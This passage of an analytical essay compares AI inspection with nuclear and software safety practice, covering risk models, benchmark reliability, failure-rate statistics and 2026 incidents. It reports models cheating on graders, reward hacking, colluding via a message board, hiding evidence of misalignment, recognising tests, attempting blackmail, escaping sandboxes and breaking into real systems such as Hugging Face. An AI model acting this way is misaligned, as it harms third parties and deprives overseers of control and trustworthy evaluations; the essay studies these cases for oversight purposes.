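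The researchers first used reports on past attacks to estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular task from one of two *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates for one model, of a ransomware attack on a smaller company, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted a language model to play various experts, and one human specialist looked over the results for implausible figures.

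In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, the expected loss fell, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to slow down skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the extreme losses that had pulled the average up. Readers can spot this artefact only because Murray and colleagues published their workings.

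Both human experts and a language model gave estimates for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. No one knows the true figure, so this does not show that the humans were right. One of the nine human experts apparently overlooked the starting estimate and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also left out how defenders might respond, and attackers now have newer tools than those assessed in the study.

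### Whether it is too early

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives the best-known reasons to doubt that AI is ready for such methods. Nuclear analysts study a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core and release radiation. AI raises concerns as different as biological weapons, job losses and loss of human control over AI, and experts disagree about many of them. Karnofsky's main example is AI that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. He found no such systems to study, no cases, and no statistics for estimating how often this would happen. Other industries took decades to develop mature methods, and analysts might not have well-founded numbers for AI until after the dangerous systems exist.

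SaferAI draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* likens AI risk management today to nuclear safety before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and presents the cyber models as a first attempt for others to improve. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can find exactly where they disagree if they use specific numbers rather than verbal judgements such as "moderate risk".

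A critic in the discussion of that post thought that asking experts for the final probability would work better than building a risk model. The critic also doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the likely impact of Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in 2026. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. The critic may be right about forecasting, since errors in many small estimates can add up. But an inspector can do little with a probability alone. Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but one thinks that few people would try and most of them would succeed, while the other thinks the reverse. They would want different safeguards, and a risk model that estimates each factor separately would show where they disagree.

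Despite his argument, Karnofsky also accepts some rough methods. He wants companies to adopt early, imperfect commitments and revise them often, as they do with software. He suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open. These commitments rest on capability thresholds. Murray and colleagues object that a threshold does not measure the risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards it triggers are enough.

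A rough model is useful for exposing assumptions, and an inspector could fairly ask a company to produce one and defend it. But it is too imprecise for grading findings as the NRC does. The NRC's white and yellow bands each span a factor of ten, and SaferAI's two groups of experts could differ by more than that about the same attack, so the choice of expert could move a finding by a whole colour or more.

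### What incident reports add

Nuclear regulators improved their lists of failures, and the estimates based on them, by collecting reports from working plants. AI companies now also have incidents to learn from, including several in 2026 in which agents got out of test environments. After one report, every inspector can check for the same failure. A report can also show that a hazard analysis was wrong, if the harm happened in a way the analysis had ruled out or never considered.

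In one respect an AI incident is easier to learn from than a reactor accident. If a company has kept the model, its settings and a log of what happened, its engineers can run the same situation a thousand times and see how often the model fails. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so one good report can help all its users, whereas a fault reported in one reactor pump may be limited to that pump.

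Failure rates are harder to get. Suppose customers report five cases in one month in which an agent deleted the wrong files. That is one failure in 2,000 tasks if the agent carried out 10,000 tasks that month, but one in two million if it carried out ten million. Without the number of tasks, a popular product may look more dangerous than a less reliable one with fewer users. Records of deliberate attacks are even poorer. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little about their failures, that victims often stay silent to protect their reputations, and that figures more than a year old may no longer apply.

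The form's contents also matter. The Federal Select Agent Program's forms, for example, left out failed inactivations. An AI incident form should record the exact model version, the tools the model had, and which safeguards failed and which held, including in near misses where the last safeguard prevented harm. With enough such reports, an analyst could estimate what share of failures have a common cause, instead of inventing a figure like the one-tenth in the bank's fault tree.

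Incident reports are least useful for the most serious failures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to predict the risk that an AI system will cause a lasting loss of human control and irreversible harm. It notes that most existing warning signs capture isolated failures, and combines such signs into an overall measure. Across 13 leading models, it found systematic differences in risk that ability alone did not explain. But no loss of control on that scale has happened, so nobody can check whether the models with high scores are the ones that would cause it. The NRC has a milder version of this problem because core damage is very rare. It studies events that could have led to core damage and uses a model of the plant to estimate how close each one came. AI researchers can collect near misses, but they don't yet have a comparable model for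 estimating how close each one came to a loss of control.

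## Whether the measurements show that the system is safe

Without a model that links near misses to disasters, an AI inspector has to rely more on direct tests of the system. An inspector needs three things from any measurement, and a boiler's pressure gauge provides them all. The reading is *repeatable*, because a colleague who takes it again gets the same answer. It is *valid*, because it measures the pressure that can burst the boiler. It also has a *limit*, such as 10 bar, that separates acceptable readings from dangerous ones.

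An inspector can use a pressure gauge to check that a boiler is operating safely because engineers have already calibrated the gauge and set a safe limit. A workshop calibrates the gauge by applying known pressures and correcting any error. The boiler's designer calculates the pressure at which the steel would fail and sets the limit well below it. An AI evaluation also produces a number, but nobody can calibrate the test in the same way, because there is no known amount of "ability to help a terrorist" to check it against.

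### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out unfamiliar rules by having it play small computer games without instructions. It isn't a safety test, but it shows how much a score can depend on the *harness*, the program that shows the model each screen, carries out its moves and determines how much it remembers. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

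The first, the Standard harness, gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history. In the Standard harness, Astra's score also varied from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested. In the second harness, its score never fell below 96.7%, even when they requested no reasoning.

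OpenAI had already found the likely reason while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this explanation.

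Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's tools. A safety inspector wants to know the most that a customer or a thief could get the model to do, so the higher score is more relevant to her. That score is only a lower bound, since someone may soon build a better harness. She also has to report which harness she used. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, corrected a comparison that TNW and others had made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

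Testers can also get several scores from a single set of runs. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but Sol kept cheating. Some of its submissions contained code to expose METR's hidden grading tests. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

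| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A boiler inspector whose gauge broke might similarly consult the owner's other instruments and the record of similar boilers, and might well reach the right judgement without having measured the pressure.

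The choice between the three methods also affects what the figure means for safety. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, so the result shows how well the model does the work it was given. But an agent that breaks into its own grading system has shown that it is able and willing to do so, and an inspector would want to know both facts, which the usual method does not count in the agent's score.

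### Whether a score tracks the danger

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes automated tests that it can't see. The benchmark became a standard measure of how well models program without help. OpenAI tracks this ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds.

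OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that an older model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In many cases the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem's description, such as a particular function name, so an otherwise correct solution without that detail would fail.

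These faults make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them look better. The test problems come from public code that companies use to train their models, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the wording or the official solution of at least some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, which contained the detail missing from the problem description.

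If correct solutions always fail the 82 faulty problems, a model that hasn't memorized the answers can't score much above 84%, however well it programs. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and nobody could tell how much of that rise was due to skill. OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro instead, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken, and OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

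Even a flawless programming test would measure only an ability, and it is uncertain whether that ability would lead to harm. In biology, language models now beat experts on written questions about laboratory methods. But a novice who wanted to make something dangerous would have to ask the right questions, recognise a good answer and then carry out the work by hand over weeks. Researchers can measure more directly how much a model helps novices by giving a randomly chosen half of a group access to it and comparing how the two halves perform in a real laboratory.

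*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. The few earlier hands-on studies typically had no more than ten participants or covered only short tasks. A trial like this comes closer to measuring the hazard than the other measurements do, but laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker would need.

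It is also expensive. Say that 5% of novices can complete a difficult procedure without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. By the standard formula they need about 435 people in each group, and every one of the 870 needs bench space, materials and supervision. (The percentages are invented, but rare successes always call for large groups.)

Trials also go out of date quickly. This one tested models from mid-2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. A finding that a model gives novices substantial help remains useful, because its more capable successors probably will too. An inspector can infer much less about the next model from a finding of little help.

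### What a run of passes shows

Developers often support a claim of safety with a list of tests that the model passed. How much this shows depends on the number of trials. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

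p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, an inspector can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million such trials. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day. This might be tolerable if the model gives the wrong opening hours for a shop, but hardly if it gives working instructions for a weapon.

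A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. OpenAI tested whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to work on. The test drew on an incident in July, when the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, exceeded its target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra's result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 6% if the test had 50 trials, or as high as 0.06% if it had 5,000.

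Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined this problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a program would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years. Correcting faults as they appear doesn't help enough. For one real program, Butler and Finelli projected from its record that the last fault that needed to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

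AI testers have an advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a large company could probably generate three million short conversations. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast testing helps with systems that receive inputs slowly, but add that someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. If a person takes two minutes to grade a conversation, three million conversations take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's working time. Companies therefore often use another AI model to grade the conversations. If that model can't detect a certain kind of harm, it will record no failures of that kind, however many trials the company runs.

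In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) looked for other grounds for confidence. The paper grew out of requirements such as fewer than one failure in a billion hours, as they later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

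They first asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for *t* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, she should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, she must either watch it do so for a billion hours first or have strong evidence of another kind.

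A developer's record is one candidate. If a company has used the same method on *n* products and all of them met the standard, their formula puts the chance that the next one will at

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fail. It also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a developer releases a much more capable model.

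Safety margins rely on a continuity that software lacks. A builder who needs a beam to carry ten tonnes can make it strong enough for 20, because a beam that holds the heavier load will also hold the lighter one. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks almost identical.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody could have known the switches were so reliable until they had been in use for a long time. Engineers have largely accepted that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate in advance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software, but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate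 extreme reliability that way.

British nuclear regulators' guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, never allowed a safety analysis to assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that failure rate takes about 30,000 trials, which is feasible. If the plant needed better protection, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism.

An AI inspector could adopt the same rule. If the bank tested its fraud filter on 3,000 representative emails without a failure, she would assume it misses one fraud in 1,000, even if its supplier claimed a lower rate. Any further protection would have to come from a different kind of safeguard, such as the daily cap on refunds.

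### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3/n rule works only if testers draw the trials from the same mix of situations that will arise in use. Software's failure rate depends on how people use it, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use test results from one environment to predict the failure rate in another.

Adversaries break this condition because they choose their inputs to cause failures. Suppose testers pick three million customer conversations at random and find no failures. A week later, someone publishes a way to disguise requests that reliably gets harmful answers, and 10,000 people a day use it. Out of a billion daily uses, the failure rate is now one in 100,000, ten times the limit the testers had established, although nobody has changed the model. The testers sampled correctly, but no customer was using the disguise at the time.

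Testers could add attacks to the test, but they would have to guess what share of real use those attacks will make up. A more useful measure of resistance may be effort, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past the system's safeguards. An inspector could compare that figure between two systems or two versions of one. But the figure depends on which attackers she hires, and it falls as soon as someone shares a working method.

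Ordinary customers also change their habits, and may start asking a chatbot medical questions or using it in a language that the testers hardly sampled. Each new version of the model also resets *n* to zero, because a correction can introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A company that updates its model monthly would therefore have to show the inspector three million new trials every month.

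### When a model recognises the test

A test is also unrepresentative if the model can tell it from real use and behaves differently as a result. Some models can tell the difference at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, attempted blackmail only after Anthropic's researchers had suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but an AI developer doesn't have to program a model to detect tests, because it can learn from its training what they tend to look like.

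The 3/n rule gives a rough estimate of how much test recognition weakens the evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which would normally put its failure rate below one in 1,000. If it recognised 95% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 150 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises to 3/150, or 2%, which is 20 times as high. If it recognised all of them, the tests would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested.

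A model that recognises a test may behave the same way in real use, but in the worst case it behaves safely only during the test. Recognition casts less doubt on a failed test than on a passed one. A model that misbehaves when it suspects a test has still shown that it can misbehave, although it may have believed the situation was fictional.

METR found it partly reassuring that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's).

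One objection is that no test result could reassure anyone if good and bad behaviour both count as warnings. METR would presumably reply that reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as how OpenAI trained the model and what its internal monitoring found. METR credits the company with not training the model on its written reasoning, which could have led it to disguise its intentions there. METR also says that a conventional test before release can't settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

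### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Inspectors need a limit to compare their measurements with. Nuclear regulators express their main limits as amounts of risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

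Engineers turn limits on harm into requirements for particular safety devices. Many industries grade these requirements by *safety integrity level* (SIL), which limits how often a device may fail when it is needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate that each level allows.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Trials without failure needed |
|---|---|---|
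| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, as Anthropic does with its AI Safety Levels. These describe what a model can do, but not how many people might misuse it, how often the safeguards may fail, or how many deaths would be too many. If a company's customer base doubles, the expected harm may double too, even though the model stays on the same side of every threshold.

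Weaknesses in the tests also affect the thresholds. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold by METR's usual method and above it by the other two.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that this loosens standards and that familiar terms disguise the change. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". In their view, the companies compare the dangers of AI to those of nuclear technology but discard the risk limits developed in the nuclear age, and they adopt terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but change their meaning. For example, a company might claim that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or saying how unlikely it has to be.

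Khlaaf and Myers West's paper is mainly about military uses of AI, where companies and officials justify haste by pointing to competition with China. They reply that Starr developed his limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They also take from him the rule that, in a democracy, technologists only estimate the risk, and elected bodies and regulators decide how much of it the public will accept. An AI company that sets its own thresholds both estimates the risk and decides how much is acceptable.

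Nuclear inspectors' practice was messier than this history of risk limits suggests, because they relied for decades on design basis accidents. A capability threshold is somewhat like a design basis accident, since both specify a serious event and require protection against it before anyone has reliable statistics. If regulators insisted on an estimate of deaths per year from a new AI model, they would probably get one, but it would rest on rough guesses like those in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks.

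Khlaaf and Myers West also treat concerns about what models might do on their own as largely speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Capability thresholds are therefore a defensible interim measure. Evaluators can test for an ability today, but they may not know how often a new kind of attack occurs until attacks have happened. With a threshold, a company also knows in advance when it has to act. And a positive test result, unlike a negative one, is fairly strong evidence about whether a system has the ability.

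The objection that companies set their own capability thresholds still holds, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its own promise to pause. A legislature or regulator could set the thresholds instead, despite the shortage of statistics.

A regulator could also start setting numerical limits where measurement is feasible. It might keep a secret, regularly renewed collection of attacks and require that a safeguard around a dangerous capability fail against no more than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind. An inspector could check this with 3,000 trials and record exactly which attacks the result covered. She would still not know how many people the model might harm, but she would be checking the safeguard against a limit set by the regulator rather than the company.

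## Whether anyone can intervene in time

A regulator might find that a safeguard fails against one attack in 100 when the limit is one in 1,000, but the finding makes nobody safer until someone acts on it. An intervention point is a point at which someone can act before the harm happens. It requires a measure that works, a signal that arrives early enough, and someone with the authority to use the measure.

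### Stopping a reactor or a laboratory

The main way to intervene in a reactor is to insert its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Instruments monitor quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure of its cooling water. When a reading crosses its limit, an automatic system inserts the rods within seconds, without anyone's approval. The operators can also insert them by hand. An NRC order takes much longer, so it suits problems that develop over weeks, such as a company's failure to maintain its generators.

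The Federal Select Agent Program can stop work at a laboratory by suspending its registration. This is effective because a microbe in a locked freezer can't infect anyone. Detection is less reliable. Dugway shipped live anthrax for about a decade before a customer noticed, and suspending its registration then could not bring back the earlier shipments.

An intervention is in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

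At Davis-Besse, nobody noticed the corrosion for years, and the NRC let the plant run for seven more weeks after it suspected cracks. The reactor lid barely held. AI agents can do harm within hours, which leaves much less time for all three steps.

### The levers at an AI company

An AI company has different levers at different stages of a model's life, and an inspector could test most of them on site.

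| Lever | What an inspector could check | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Watch staff stop a run, and time them | Anyone can train their own copy further |
| Isolating test environments | Try to reach the internet from inside one | Each user decides whether to isolate the model |
| Protecting the parameters | Try to copy them from an ordinary employee's account | Nothing left to protect |
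| Limiting internal use | Compare the agents now running with those the company has approved | Covers only the developer's own staff |
| Filters, and tiered access that reserves some abilities for approved customers | Send test attacks, some from an unapproved account | Users can remove the filters and skip the approval |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Confirm that the old version still runs, and time the switch | Users keep whichever version they like |
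| Withdrawal from all customers | Rehearse it on one product, and look for copies at cloud partners | Downloaded copies stay in use |

These checks concern the system, the facility or the company, so the inspector needs a complete list of the model's copies but not a map of its internals. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down every use of the research model's family, but six days later it found and shut down another version. An inspector could search the company's servers for files whose hash matches the model's, but even slight further training changes the hash, so the search would miss any copy that had been trained further.

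Withdrawing a model is the intervention a company will be most reluctant to make, because customers depend on its products. If the bank has no other way to answer its customers' emails, the developer will come under pressure to leave a faulty model running. The bank's inspector could therefore ask to see the assistant switched off for an afternoon while human staff take over.

### Open-weight models

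An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. Once thousands of people have the file, the developer can't take it back. Websites may agree to delete it, but people who have already copied it can keep it. They can switch off any filter that came with the model, and with modest further training they can often stop it from refusing dangerous requests. If the developer publishes a corrected version, attackers can keep using the flawed one. The developer also can't see what people ask their copies to do, so it can't use those requests to detect misuse.

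Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because any researcher can examine the parameters, but they are also the hardest to correct. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and whether equally capable models are already public. If they are, one more release takes away few useful ways to intervene. But if a model is the first of its kind to offer a dangerous ability, nearly all the inspection has to happen before release, using tests that are poor at ruling out danger. A cautious developer could keep such a model on its own servers for some months, while it can still withdraw it, and then publish the parameters if no serious problem appears.

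### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolated test environments to contain them. The models got out through an internal service that the environments shared. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report.

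| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that someone has taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
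| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to evidence of its agents' role |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Redwood Research, a non-profit, and METR investigated the incident together. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, describes about 1,200 agents that used the message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

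Eight days passed between the first break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after the alert. The delay before the break-in mattered more, because OpenAI could still have prevented the attack. A team had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and security staff had traced suspicious activity to the evaluation two weeks before it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

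On 27 June OpenAI had a warning sign and a working way to intervene. The staff on call could have recommended stopping but judged it unnecessary. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' cooperation meant. OpenAI had no rule, like those in a nuclear plant's technical specifications, that required it to stop when such a warning sign appeared.

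OpenAI has since adopted something similar. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face, so a response within an hour or two would have been fast enough. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and its engineers already knew which attack the monitors needed to catch. When OpenAI published the report in August, it was still building a tool that could stop evaluations across the whole company.

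### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified all three incidents by the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

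These agents didn't have to break out of their test environments, because the internet connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the environments. Anthropic had told the agents they had no internet access, and they mostly assumed the real companies were part of the exercise. But one older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped.

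People may have very little time to intervene. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the site's security software removed it. Under a rule like OpenAI's, staff might still have been discussing the alert when the harm happened. Anthropic has since added a program to its test environments that automatically blocks any escape attempt it detects, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to the reactor's automatic shutdown, provided the program detects the attempt. An inspector could stage some escape attempts and see how many it stops.

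### What a routine inspection could have found

An inspector could have found Anthropic's open connection in minutes by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment, a check about as simple as holding a smoke stick at a laboratory door. Anthropic accepts that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped, and it now asks its partners to verify the isolation before each evaluation. But the environment belonged to a contractor, so an inspector with access only to Anthropic's own facilities would have missed the fault. Yearly inspections would also be too infrequent for a setting that an engineer can change in a moment.

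The same test would have found nothing wrong in a later case. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its evaluations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. To prevent the incident, they would have needed limits on what the model could do online and a way to stop it when it exceeded them.

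OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws that nobody had yet reported, so no checklist could have included them. But a routine inspector could have asked which services the supposedly separate environments shared, and what would happen if an agent took control of one. Nuclear regulators ask this question about common-cause failure, and she could have asked it without knowing about any particular flaw. She could also have arranged a drill, with a false alarm at night, to see who would stop the evaluation and how long it took. If she had read the alert log in the first week of July, she would have found that staff had connected suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue. Resident inspectors are more likely than occasional visitors to read such a log in time to intervene.

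Testing the models might have helped least. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including an exercise the model can't solve within the permitted limits.

An inspector could have examined the training more easily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports evidence that models learn harmful habits in training tasks where they can earn rewards by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. The company's automated monitors had flagged many faulty tasks in its real training, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. An inspector could ask an independent expert to review 50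 of the dismissed warnings. This would show how well the company's own checks worked, though not how its next model would behave.

### The pauses of 2026

After the incidents, both companies showed they could stop work. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some tasks remained off pending manual review.

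Anthropic had also intervened in training before it knew of any breach. In February it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use. These are better examples of timely intervention than the summer's pauses, because the company acted on signs of trouble in training. These steps were evidently not enough, since the first breaches also date from April.

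OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of training runs and tests involving its Astra models would stay paused until they met a new security standard. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that this pause lasted until 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

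The general pauses were therefore over well before December. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company first had its own agents attack the new defences. The agents escaped from their environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it then fixed.

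Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

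The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for days or weeks and then restart it. They are weaker evidence that it would withdraw a product customers rely on, because they mainly affected training, testing and the company's own use of its models. The case closest to what an inspector would hope to see is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it failed a test, before customers had the model.

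Even so, each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. A rival that was less worried, or had less money, might have carried on. An inspector could at least verify a pause. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips, so she could compare the company's announcement with its job records and the data centre's electricity use. She would also have to check that the company had not moved the training elsewhere and that other work on the same chips was not masking it.

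### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives some of these powers to a public authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office.

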